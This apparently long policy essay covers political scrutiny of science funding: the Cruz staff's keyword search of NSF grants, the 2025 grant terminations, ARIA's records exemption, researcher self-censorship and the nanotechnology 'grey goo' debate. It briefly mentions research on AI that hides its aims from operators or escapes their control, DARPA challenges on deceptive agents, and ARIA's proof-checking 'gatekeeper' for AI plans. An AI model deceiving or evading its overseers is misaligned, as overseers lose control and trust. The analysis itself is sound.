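In October 2024 Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report alleging that 3,483 NSF grants, worth $2.05 billion, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives". They released the list of grants the following February. The staff had searched for 699 words and phrases in five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. They explained their method in an appendix, so we can follow the number of grants at each step.

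| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| Download all grants awarded between January 2021 and April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one listed word | 29,099 |
| Drop those with only one | 25,981 |
| Apply a spreadsheet formula that checks the context | 12,295 |
| Again drop those with only one | 6,580 |
| Drop scientific uses of ambiguous words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 of the remaining grants and drop 31 | 3,483 |

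Nine in ten NSF grants contained a listed word and four in five contained at least two, so the list alone ruled out few grants. The selection depended almost entirely on the formula, which the staff did not publish, and on their judgement about which uses of the words were scientific.

Hicks (2025), a philosopher of science who uses similar text searches, noticed in the critique *Weaponized metascience* that the staff dropped grants with a single match twice. The first pass should have left none to drop, yet the second removed 5,715 grants. Hicks suspected a reporting error or a fault in the code. A more innocent explanation is possible, since the formula ran between the two passes and may have cancelled some matches, leaving other grants with only one. Outsiders can't settle this without the formula.

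The staff's reading suggests an error rate of about 2 percent, or 31 of 1,461 grants. At that rate, the 2,053 grants they did not read individually would contain about 44 more mistakes. The House Science Committee Democrats put the number of mistakes at more than 70, apparently by applying the rate to the whole list.

Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* found far more mistakes in an independent reading of 100 grants chosen at random from the list. It judged that 40 fitted Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. Given the sample size, the true share of clear mistakes is probably between 30 and 50 percent, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 grants. These were one person's judgments on a subjective question, but the blogger agreed with Cruz that the government had funded a lot of bad work of this kind.

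ProPublica used a language model to sort the grants, and its reporters then read the doubtful ones. They found a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, which the search had apparently flagged for the words "diversify" and "female". A project on disease sensors used "POC" to mean "point of care", but the abbreviation can also mean "people of color".

Most of the gap between 2 and 40 percent comes from a disagreement about what counts as a mistake. About nine in ten of the blog's clear mistakes were ordinary science projects with a sentence promising to involve women or minorities. Cruz's staff counted such a promise as ideology. But a 2010 law lists wider participation by women and underrepresented groups among the seven goals that NSF's "broader impacts" criterion must serve, and Cruz's staff never mentioned that criterion. Some scientists had not chosen the suspect words themselves.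 Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist who studies flooding in Houston, found that the ones in his project probably came from NSF's standard description of the funding programme, written during Trump's first term.

### AI risk and the word list

Cruz's staff searched for "biases", "discrimination", "polarization" and "systemic", but not for "trustworthy", "responsible", "safety", "misinformation", "catastrophic" or "extinction". The UK institute used "systemic" in the name of its first grants, and the EU uses it for the most serious risks from AI.

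If the university group from the first section wrote in its abstract that it would measure "systemic biases in how models answer test questions", the abstract would contain two listed words, so both filters for single matches would leave it in the results. If the group instead wrote, more boldly, that it would find out whether a model hides its aims and could escape its operators' control, the search would find nothing.

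Outreach was the greater danger for AI researchers. The Nebraska project on self-driving cars, one of NSF's 2023 safe AI awards, promised priority to students from underrepresented minorities, and both "underrepresented" and "minorities" are on the list of suspect words. WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz’s list of ‘woke’ science includes self-driving cars* reports that at least one self-driving car project was on Cruz's list of grants, though it may not have been the Nebraska one. Cruz's staff gave only one prominent example about AI, a $5 million project at three universities on racial and gender equity in AI education.

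These searches cover the whole grant description, so a label in the title gives little protection. A group can rename its work "secure AI" and still be flagged because a sentence about a summer school contains a suspect word.

### The terminations of 2025

After President Trump's orders against DEI programmes in January 2025, NSF's leaders told staff to check about 10,000 existing grants that contained suspect words. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, every word NSF used was also on Cruz's list. On 11 February Cruz published his full database of grants and asked for "significant scrutiny" of them. Shumpei Maruyama, a cell biologist and immigrant whose work was in the database, told Undark (2025) that just being included was "scary".

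NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had announced the safe AI grants two years earlier, issued new priorities on 18 April, and NSF began terminating grants around the same time. NSF (2025) named DEI, environmental justice and misinformation among the subjects of the grants it ended. It said it would no longer support research to combat "misinformation" if that research could be used to infringe on Americans' freedom of speech. It also told applicants that "there is not a list of words" to avoid, although its staff had been using one that winter.

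*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that DOGE, the White House's cost-cutting team, had counted 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet listing about 430 grants worth $328 million (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). By 21 May the total had passed 1,700, including about 800 from NSF's education directorate and nearly 300 from its social science directorate, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* (2025). Nearly 200 of the cancelled grants belonged to Harvard, which the administration was punishing as an institution.

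NSF normally ends a grant early only after finding that the recipient has broken its terms, and the recipient can appeal. In 2025 it ended grants without accusing the scientists of anything, then refused to hear appeals on the grounds that there was no accusation to dispute.

The matching words make it likely that Cruz's staff influenced NSF's review, but they don't prove that his database decided which grants ended. Internal messages from May 2025, which NSF released in October 2026, mention other lists from the White House and the Florida governor's office. Some terminations look like the result of a crude search. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a study of immune cells in the eye that lost $490,000 after its researchers wrote of the cells' "diversity", though nobody gave a reason for the cut.

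In 2025, a scientist's chances of having a grant protected by the courts depended heavily on where they worked and who had sued, and much less on what they studied. In February a federal judge barred the administration from cancelling grants because they supported DEI, but an appeals court suspended that order in March. On 23 June a judge in California ordered agencies to restore the grants of researchers at the University of California, and NSF complied. On 1 August a judge in New York refused to do the same for 16 states that had sued. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in a case about health research, that disputes over terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but does not normally order an agency to restart a project. In September a judge in Boston found the cuts to Harvard unlawful.

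### Which AI projects lost their money

According to Nextgov/FCW, NSF ended work on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and nearly two dozen projects on disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled machines, and scholarships for cybersecurity students. *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research*, in the Indianapolis business paper IBJ, adds to this list research on how AI could reduce bias in medical information and work on AI literacy. NSF also cut a project to get around internet censorship in China and Iran, although it defended its policy as protecting free speech.

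None of these projects concerned loss of control, AI-made weapons or mass deaths. The closest were projects on protecting computer-controlled machines, the field most of NSF's safe AI grantees came from. The safe AI awards continued.

This shouldn't reassure anyone much. The keyword searches and new priorities were aimed at diversity and online speech, not research on catastrophic AI risk, and NSF had little of that research to cut. None of the 13 safe AI projects examined earlier named a catastrophe, so a search for "extinction" would probably have found nothing in them. A hostile politician would need only a different word list, and could take terms such as "deception" and "rogue behavior" from DARPA's guide to AI Forge.

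Track F shows how a protective label can fail. "Trust" sounded harmless when NSF chose it in 2021, but it became suspect once Republicans associated it with the policing of speech. NIST likewise removed "responsible AI" from its partners' research agreement in 2025 because the administration associated the term with work on bias. Such labels protect research as long as overseers don't know, or don't mind, what else the labels cover. Broad labels are the most vulnerable because scientists with very different aims share them, which is how work on catastrophic risk lost the label "safety" at the American institute.

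### The order of August 2025

Keyword searches find grants after an agency has made them. In August 2025 President Trump moved political scrutiny to an earlier stage with an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. The order requires each agency to have a senior appointee review both solicitations and awards. Until an agency had such a process, it could not publish a new solicitation without the appointee's approval, except as required by law. Awards must "demonstrably advance" the president's priorities, and appointees may not simply defer to peer reviewers.

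To justify a permanent check on every solicitation, Trump cited a study claiming that more than a quarter of new NSF grants had gone to DEI and "other far-left initiatives". The claim matches the 27 percent that the Cruz staff's search found for 2024, which covered only the first months of that year. A large part of that search's results were wrong. If the blog's sample is representative of those months, the true share would be 11 percent, or 16 percent with the borderline cases.

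The order could make political influence harder to see. When an agency terminates a grant, the abstract and dollar amount stay on record and the scientist can object, but when an appointee deletes a topic from a draft solicitation, scientists never apply and public databases have no record of it. The 2023 call for safe AI research covered systems that competently pursue unintended objectives. An appointee alarmed by that phrase could now remove it without giving a public reason.

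There is no good public evidence that this has happened to research on AI risk. DARPA published the AI Forge challenges ten months after the order, and they explicitly mention agents that deceive their operators. But the programme is a weak test, because the White House had asked for it and it pays researchers through subcontracts, to which the order may not apply. A better test would be a proposal for the same research from an agency whose appointee had received no such request.

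### What records requests have uncovered

The internal NSF messages came out through a Freedom of Information Act request, but officials blacked out the list of misinformation grants, so readers can't check whether any of those projects dealt with AI. People on the right use records laws too. In November 2024, America First Legal, founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued NSF for its officials' employment records, according to the House Science Committee Democrats.

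In 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's equivalent law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on. His department ran the AI Security Institute, but the answers contained nothing about its grants.

These requests embarrassed politicians and revealed who was interfering in grant decisions, which neither NSF nor the White House had volunteered. The public learned little from them about research on AI risk, and none uncovered a grant on catastrophic risk that a funder had hidden or cancelled.

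### ARIA and the exemption from freedom of information

The British government exempted one research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), from the Freedom of Information Act in the 2022 act that created it. The government modelled ARIA on DARPA and gave it an initial budget of £800 million.

Ministers argued in Parliament that ARIA, as a very small agency, should spend its time on research rather than paperwork, and that scientists would take bolder risks without constant scrutiny. They also pointed out that ARIA must still send its annual report and accounts to Parliament, that the National Audit Office audits it, and that the public can still send information requests to government departments and the universities that receive its money.

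Chi Onwurah, who led for Labour on the ARIA bill and now chairs the Commons science committee, wanted the agency to be subject to freedom of information law. Opponents of the exemption in Parliament feared cronyism, a sensitive subject after ministers had awarded pandemic contracts to people with political connections. They also pointed out that DARPA is subject to American records law and receives only a few dozen requests a year. This seems to me the strongest argument on either side, because it undermines the claim that requests would create too much paperwork, and British law already lets public bodies withhold commercial secrets. The government had a large majority and kept the exemption.

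ARIA has since written openly about extreme AI risk. In explaining its work on mathematics for safe AI, it states that future AI systems will be powerful enough to threaten human civilisation on a global scale. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, opened in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist known for work on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, joined the programme as scientific director.

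The programme's idea is that an AI system should act on something important only after a separate "gatekeeper" has checked its plan. The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of which outcomes count as harmful. The AI must supply a proof that its plan keeps the probability of those outcomes below a set limit, and a simple program checks the proof. Because the check does not depend on the AI's motives, it should work even on a system with bad aims. This is a more ambitious version of what the Nebraska team did for small driving networks, and it has the same difficulty that someone must first define harm precisely.

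Safeguarded AI's stated aims are closer to catastrophic risk than those of any of NSF's 2023 safe AI awards, and ARIA gave it nearly four times what NSF had offered for its whole programme. But ARIA's exemption from records requests probably doesn't explain its frankness. ARIA published its reasoning voluntarily, so anyone could ridicule it without filing a request. The UK institute, which does have to answer records requests, also writes openly about AI that escapes human control.

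Another part of the 2022 act may matter more. It allows ARIA to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits even when the risk of failure is high. By the reasoning in the first section, this reduces the blame an official faces when a project fails, because Parliament has already told critics to expect failures. NSF's programme officers have no such clause to cite, and most of their grants can be searched by keyword.

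The exemption limits what outsiders can learn when ARIA's plans change. ARIA's staff can announce a new direction for a programme without releasing the advice, rejected bids or arguments behind it. The public cannot demand these and has to rely on Parliament to ask. In September 2026, Onwurah's committee took up ARIA's governance alongside its questions about AI safety.

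## How scientists reworded and dropped projects under earlier political pressure

Learning how scientists themselves respond to political pressure requires asking them what they did, or comparing what they wrote before and after politicians took an interest. Nobody seems to have done this for research on catastrophic AI risk, but there is good evidence from studies of sex, politics, climate and minority health.

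### The list that reached NIH by mistake

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to take back the money for five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Four of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour. The amendment failed by two votes. In October other Republicans asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. The next day a committee aide sent Zerhouni's office the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, mostly on sex, drug use and HIV. The Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore the list, which a conservative Christian lobby later claimed as its own. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it anyway, found them all sound and withdrew no money.

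The researchers had lost nothing, so any changes they made afterwards were out of caution. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner reported what they did next. She interviewed 30 of them by telephone in 2005 and 2006, for about an hour each, then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants the politicians or the list had named, and 82 replied.

Of those 82, 51 percent said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of new NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH's own project officers often recommended such deletions, which most of the researchers considered cosmetic. A few said an officer had suggested changes that would have meant doing a different project.

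Another 7 percent reframed their studies. One researcher gave up a plan to study single people with minority sexual preferences and studied sexual health among married heterosexual couples instead, a clear case of drift. A further 17 percent dropped studies or chose not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work had no political chance. Kempner's abstract combines these two groups when it describes a quarter of the sample as eliminating whole topics, but only the 17 percent dropped work. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left academic research.

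More than half of Kempner's respondents agreed that NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to their trust that self-censorship would protect them. All but eight had already applied to NIH again, and even those who called their place on the list a "badge of honor" edited their applications.

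The survey has no comparison group of sex researchers who weren't on the list, so it can't show how many would have dropped a study anyway. People were also recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. Half of those invited didn't answer, and if none of them had dropped anything, the share who did would fall from 17 percent to about 9. The true share could also be higher than 17 percent, because three people refused to take part for fear that someone might subpoena the data. Everyone in the sample had already won an NIH grant, so students who avoided the field are missing. Kempner also pointed out that once researchers had removed the words, nobody could use a keyword search to find out whether NIH was funding less research on sex.

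### Political science under the Coburn amendment

In March 2013 Congress went further and restricted NSF's political science funding by law. Senator Tom Coburn, a Republican from Oklahoma, had first wanted to end NSF's political science programme and give the money to cancer research, according to the American Historical Association. The milder amendment that passed let NSF fund only political science that its director certified as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". The director also had to publish a reason for each certification, according to the text in The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013). One Republican and one Democrat co-sponsored the amendment, which passed by voice vote after a week-long debate.

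NSF at first tried to keep its normal procedure for its political science programme, which was worth about $10 million. Reviewers would still judge a proposal on its merits, then also advise whether it met either of Coburn's two purposes (Science on the Net's *NSF cedes little ground on political science reviews*). In July, though, NSF cancelled one of the programme's two annual calls for proposals, citing budget uncertainty. Coburn's spokesman could not say whether the amendment was responsible. John Aldrich, a political scientist, suspected that officials were waiting for the restriction to expire on 30 September, since NSF still planned its January call (Scientific American's *NSF Cancels Political Science Funding*).

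The NSF director's position helps explain why cancelling might have looked attractive. Normally a director can defend a grant by pointing to expert review. Under the amendment, the director had to publicly claim that each grant served national security or the economy, and critics could then mock the claim as well as the grant.

The evidence on what scientists did is anecdotal. Jane Mansbridge, who studies democracy at Harvard, told Scientific American that she would not apply in January because she doubted her proposal on negotiation would qualify. According to Boston University's *Congress Cuts Political Science Research Grants*, John Gerring did not know whether he could continue his project, which collected historical data spanning millennia. The reviewers' new question gave applicants an obvious reason to add a paragraph on security or growth, but nobody seems to have counted how many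 did so or compared proposals from before and after. The best-documented effect is the cancelled call, which shut out every applicant regardless of topic.

Funding resumed the next fiscal year, but members of Congress kept asking about individual grants, according to *Political Science at the NSF*. NSF later replaced the programme with two others, one called Security and Preparedness.

### "Climate change" in NSF abstracts

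Climate researchers faced no such law after the 2016 election, but the president wanted to eliminate climate programmes. NPR's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017) reported a sharp fall that year in the number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary, and a slight rise in the use of "extreme weather" and "environmental change". Four researchers, who feared for their funding if named, told NPR they had removed the term from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who did.

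Some scientists told NPR that after NSF had approved their projects, its programme officers encouraged them to leave "climate change" out of the public descriptions, so only the label changed. Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, thought the officers were trying to protect science in a hostile environment. Even researchers who avoided the term had seen no evidence of politicians interfering in which proposals won funding.

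*NPR Exaggerates Data To Show Scientists Are Self-Censoring For Fear Of Trump*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, accepted that the number of grants with these mentions had dropped by 40 percent in 2017, but fairly objected that there had been a similar drop between 2010 and 2012. The number had also fallen from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016, all under President Obama. Because the count varies so much anyway, a drop in any one year is weak evidence of fear. The interviews are better evidence that scientists reworded their projects, but four people are too few to show how common this was.

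The later fall is much larger. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a drop of 83 percent, though Grist reports it as 77. Part of the drop came from NSF making fewer awards of every kind. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* puts the shortfall at roughly 25 percent for NSF and NIH together, compared with the previous decade. If climate grants had shrunk only by that much, there would have been about 670 in 2025. The other 520 or so must be projects that NSF declined, that nobody proposed, or that went by another name, and the count doesn't show how many of each there were.

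Grist reported that Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes "weather extremes" instead of "climate change", and has seen proposals that are plainly about climate change succeed as long as they avoid the phrase. In late 2024, Ford's team promised in a proposal to consult a diverse group of farmers. The National Science Foundation liked the proposal but made the team change this to "all American farmers" before approving it. An anonymous scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist about losing a project on growing plants without soil, which had little to do with climate and had carried a climate label only to please the Biden administration.

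Rewording a project can also change its research question. Ethan Roberts, who leads a union at one of the department's laboratories, explained that a study of how weather affects a crop disease might become a study of the disease, with the weather as background. The experiment may be identical, but the paper would give farmers less information about a warming world. Scientists may also keep the new wording after the pressure ends. Austin Becker of the University of Rhode Island began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during Trump's first term and still does.

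### Changed words and changed aims since 2025

Pressure has been heavier since January 2025 because agencies have ended grants as well as criticising them, and researchers have measured the response more carefully. Across 17,701 new NIH grants, the frequency of words about diversity and related subjects fell 25 percent between January 2024 and June 2025 (BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*). The researchers also compared 1,967 grants with their earlier versions and found that these words had disappeared at ten times the rate of ordinary ones.

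Scientists sometimes made these edits because a funder asked them to. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to request new text, with "the DEI language removed", from scientists whose projects mentioned diversity without promoting it. Jenna Norton, who works at NIH, said in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* that programme officers saw only the words flagged in each grant, never the full list of flagged words.

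In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked these edits in the summaries of 37,790 continuing NIH awards. In 2024, 5,461 of the summaries contained at least one of 235 terms that NIH reportedly began to screen for later. By 2025, about 40 percent of those 5,461 contained none of the terms. Over the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 summaries with such terms had lost them all.

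The edits also distorted the government's accounts, because NIH uses software that reads grant text to calculate its spending on each subject. Among continuing projects in the minority health category, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The rest kept their money but were no longer counted in the total. NIH's published figure for minority health fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year, and projects with edited group names accounted for about a fifth of the fall among the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed.

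Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a population, to see whether more than the wording had changed. In 20, only the wording differed. In 49, the editors had changed an aim, outcome or other element of the study that concerned the population, and in one they had rewritten the whole summary. The reviewers often disagreed at first, so these counts are approximate.

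Clinical trials offer a partial check on whether the research changed along with the project summaries, because researchers register trials separately. Trials linked to projects that had dropped a population's name ended early slightly more often than others (4.5 against 2.5 percent), but the gap could be chance. Seven of 45 trials dropped the same population from their entry criteria, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary had not changed. So the stated aims changed a lot and the trials changed less, though Xie and colleagues had under two years of trial records, and changes in research can take longer to appear.

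Pressure on grants can also affect work that no agency pays for. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, studied 28,081 economics working papers, which economists post before journal review, so the dates are close to the time of writing. After the government's list of suspect words became public, the share of abstracts that used its words about gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points more at American universities that depend heavily on federal research money than at those that depend on it less. The gap remained when they left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves.

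Roughly half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so fewer such papers were appearing, or their authors were describing them without any listed word. Environmental words became rarer even though papers about the environment did not, which is consistent with relabelling. These estimates are fragile because the overall result is of borderline statistical significance and shrinks by about half when the economists classify authors by their own university instead of their team's.

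Surveys give more direct evidence of dropped work. SciOPS, a panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, found that 55 percent had edited keywords in their proposals since January 2025. Of 280 scientists at 131 universities, including computer scientists, almost half had reframed research topics and more than a third had abandoned plans to study at least one topic, according to its researchers' article in The Conversation, *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. In Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*, 20 percent of researchers reported avoiding topics because of state laws and policies. The share was 29 percent in states that restrict teaching on "divisive concepts" or have similar laws.

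Supporters of the administration have welcomed this kind of data. DeepAudit, a group that used AI to analyse NSF abstracts from 1990 to 2025, found that the share with diversity terms had fallen back to its 2001 level. Its research director took this as a sign that the government was dealing with biased research, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. NSF did end many such projects, so that may be partly right, but the share would also have fallen if scientists had deleted the words and carried on with the same research.

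### What the same shares would mean for AI

If the leaders of the 13 safe AI projects that NSF funded in 2023 and 2024 had come under similar political pressure, some might have reworded or dropped projects, as other scientists did.

| Response | With the shares in Kempner's survey | With the shares in the SciOPS survey |
|---|---|---|
| Change words in a proposal | 7 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Reframe a study or topic | 1 of 13 | About 6 of 13 |
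| Drop a study or a planned topic | 2 of 13 | At least 4 of 13 |

The surveys gave similar results for rewording but not for the rest, partly because their questions differed. Kempner asked about one controversy in which nobody lost a grant, whereas the SciOPS scientists were reacting to a year of cuts. It is also easier to abandon a plan than a study. The rows can overlap, since one person may do all three. If the edits went as they did at NIH, about five of the seven reworded abstracts would also state different aims, and readers wouldn't know whether the experiments had changed until the papers came out.

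The numbers for AI are probably different. No politician has circulated a list of researchers who study loss of control, so the pressure has been weaker. Most of the 13 teams also had nothing alarming to delete, because NSF's call for proposals had not mentioned catastrophe. Officials may therefore have made much of the adjustment while drafting the call, which a survey of grant holders would not capture.

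Scientists who study catastrophic AI risk also have other sources of money, since philanthropies, companies and the British government all fund work on misalignment. A quarter of Kempner's respondents became more likely to look for money outside NIH, but in interviews they said that only federal grants could pay for large projects. Some climate researchers have looked abroad. Dana Fisher of American University told Grist about a Norwegian grant to study American climate policy during George W. Bush's presidency. Under pressure, fewer AI researchers might abandon a topic than the table implies, while more might stop seeking public money for it. Public funders' portfolios would then look politically safer but contain less of the research.

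Money can also pull research towards a subject. A team that applies to DARPA's AI Forge, for example, might shift its work towards an operator's needs without being afraid of anyone. Kempner would not have counted that as self-censorship, because the survey counted only changes that people blamed on the controversy. Kempner acknowledged that every scientist shapes proposals to suit a funder. A similar survey of AI researchers could find very little fear and still miss many of the changes they made to win funding.

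Rewording a project helps only when critics object to its wording. Xie and colleagues found that NIH projects on sexual and gender minorities were terminated far more often than their vocabulary predicted. Records listed 47 percent of them as terminated at some point, compared with 5 percent of all awards, although many may since have regained their funding. Most projects with as many suspect words about other groups were not terminated. The researchers infer that officials objected to the population itself. If so, rewording could not have satisfied them. If a future committee objected to research on misaligned AI itself, and not just to a label such as "safety", scientists would gain much less from renaming their projects.

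## Nanotechnology funding and the fear of self-replicating machines

Rewording a proposal can't win over a funder who rejects its subject. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had this problem in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the 1980s he popularised the word as the name for a future industry of molecular machines, and warned that machines able to copy themselves could destroy life on Earth. The US government later set up a large research programme under the same name, but it did not study that danger.

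### Drexler's warning and the new programme

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", devices that would build objects molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. He expected them to end pollution, greatly lengthen life and open up the solar system. He also wrote that thinking machines, and assemblers able to copy themselves, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a cover story in *Chemical & Engineering News*, quoted that warning. If one machine and all its copies each took 1,000 seconds to copy themselves, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. If they could feed on ordinary matter, they might turn the living world into copies of themselves, an outcome nicknamed "grey goo".

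In 2000, as the US government was preparing its National Nanotechnology Initiative, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine, writing that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then brought the idea of killer swarms of tiny robots to a much larger public. Federal spending on nanotechnology still rose from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004, according to *Contradictory intent* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), a study of federal nanotechnology legislation.

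The best-known reply came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who had campaigned for a national programme. Drexler quoted him as calling the warnings a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from the field. Officials were more diplomatic. Clayton Teague, who directed the initiative's coordination office, maintained that it had paid attention to nanotechnology's effects on society from the beginning (National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, 2006). The initiative's plans supported this claim better than its grants did. NSF invited proposals on these effects in the 2001 fiscal year but received few and funded none, according to House Committee on Science staff in the hearing record *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003).

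### Fingers, enzymes and factories

Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To put one atom in the right place, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atom.

Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum printed with three further letters. He denied that assemblers needed such fingers, saying they would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position and let them bond, much as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon or copper. He added that if Drexler meant equally precise chemistry without water, such chemistry had "eluded us for centuries".

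Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to meet. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions could work reliably.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle the question. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on what chemists had managed so far. The factories Drexler described in 2003 could build more factories, but they had no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", so they were some way from grey goo. He now stressed deliberate abuse and military competition, and compared failing to develop the technology to "unilateral disarmament". He was therefore asking for more research on national security grounds, as DARPA would do with AI Forge.

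Smalley closed with an emotional appeal, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

### What Congress wrote into the 2003 act

The House Science Committee approved a nanotechnology bill in May 2003. Two committee members, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, later led the 2023 letter complaining that AI safety researchers made claims without evidence. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, persuaded the committee to add the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that researchers should study, but he failed to reserve 5 percent of the money for research on nanotechnology's effects on society (Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003)). The full House then rejected an amendment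 requiring toxicology research and passed the bill 405 to 19, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

The president signed the final act on 3 December 2003, two days after the cover date of the magazine that carried the debate. Several phrases in U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* differ from the earlier version in the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

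| Subject | House committee's bill, May 2003 | Final act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing", with the barriers, a timetable and a research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly", with none of these |
| Risk study | "Safe nanotechnology" | "Responsible development" |
| Self-replicating machines and their release | Listed in the risk study | Listed in the risk study |
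| Machine intelligence | "Nonhuman intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

The change in the first row made the study nearly pointless, because scientists already knew that self-assembly worked. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when water freezes. A trade newsletter excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* compared the new question to asking whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

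The NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study, according to The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine that took Drexler's side and cited an admission by an Alliance official. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed talk of a plot. But he also said that legitimate scientists had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", and he doubted that the new study would cover them, "knowing the parties influencing the study" (Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*). Drexler had cofounded the Foresight Institute, but a *US News* journalist reported the quotations.

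The act does contain the reported clause on AI. Section 2 requires the programme to ensure that people consider societal concerns while they develop nanotechnology, including its possible use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause was still in force after amendments at the end of 2022. Congress had therefore put superhuman AI into a law that governed NSF's grants two decades before NSF left the most extreme risks out of its call for safe AI research. But the clause covers AI only as a possible product of nanotechnology, and reserves no money for studying it.

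Fisher and Mahajan offer a generous reading, in which Congress was guarding against an unlikely but very serious danger, and a cynical one, in which it was soothing an anxious public. The defeat of Sherman's 5 percent proposal supports the cynical reading. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the act because the field had matured (PCAST (2023)). Ending it would also remove the clause on AI.

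### The 2006 review

Congress assigned both studies to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The council appointed a committee of 23 people from universities, companies and other organisations. NSF, one of the agencies under review, paid for the work.

The act listed self-replicating machines and AI among the subjects of the risk study. The National Research Council's committee wrote in the preface to its report that assessing "futuristic" topics such as AI would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", and the report's chapter on responsible development deals mainly with toxic particles, workers' health and regulation.

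Congress named self-replicating machines in the 2003 act, and the experts left them out anyway. This complicates the argument that officials will take up an extreme risk once a law names it, which the European tender and the American assessment of extinction risk both seemed to support. The difference may lie in what each law required. The 2022 law on catastrophic risk requires estimates of likelihood and severity by a deadline, which nobody can satisfy by calling the subject premature. The 2003 act required only a judgment on whether the country needed standards or guidelines.

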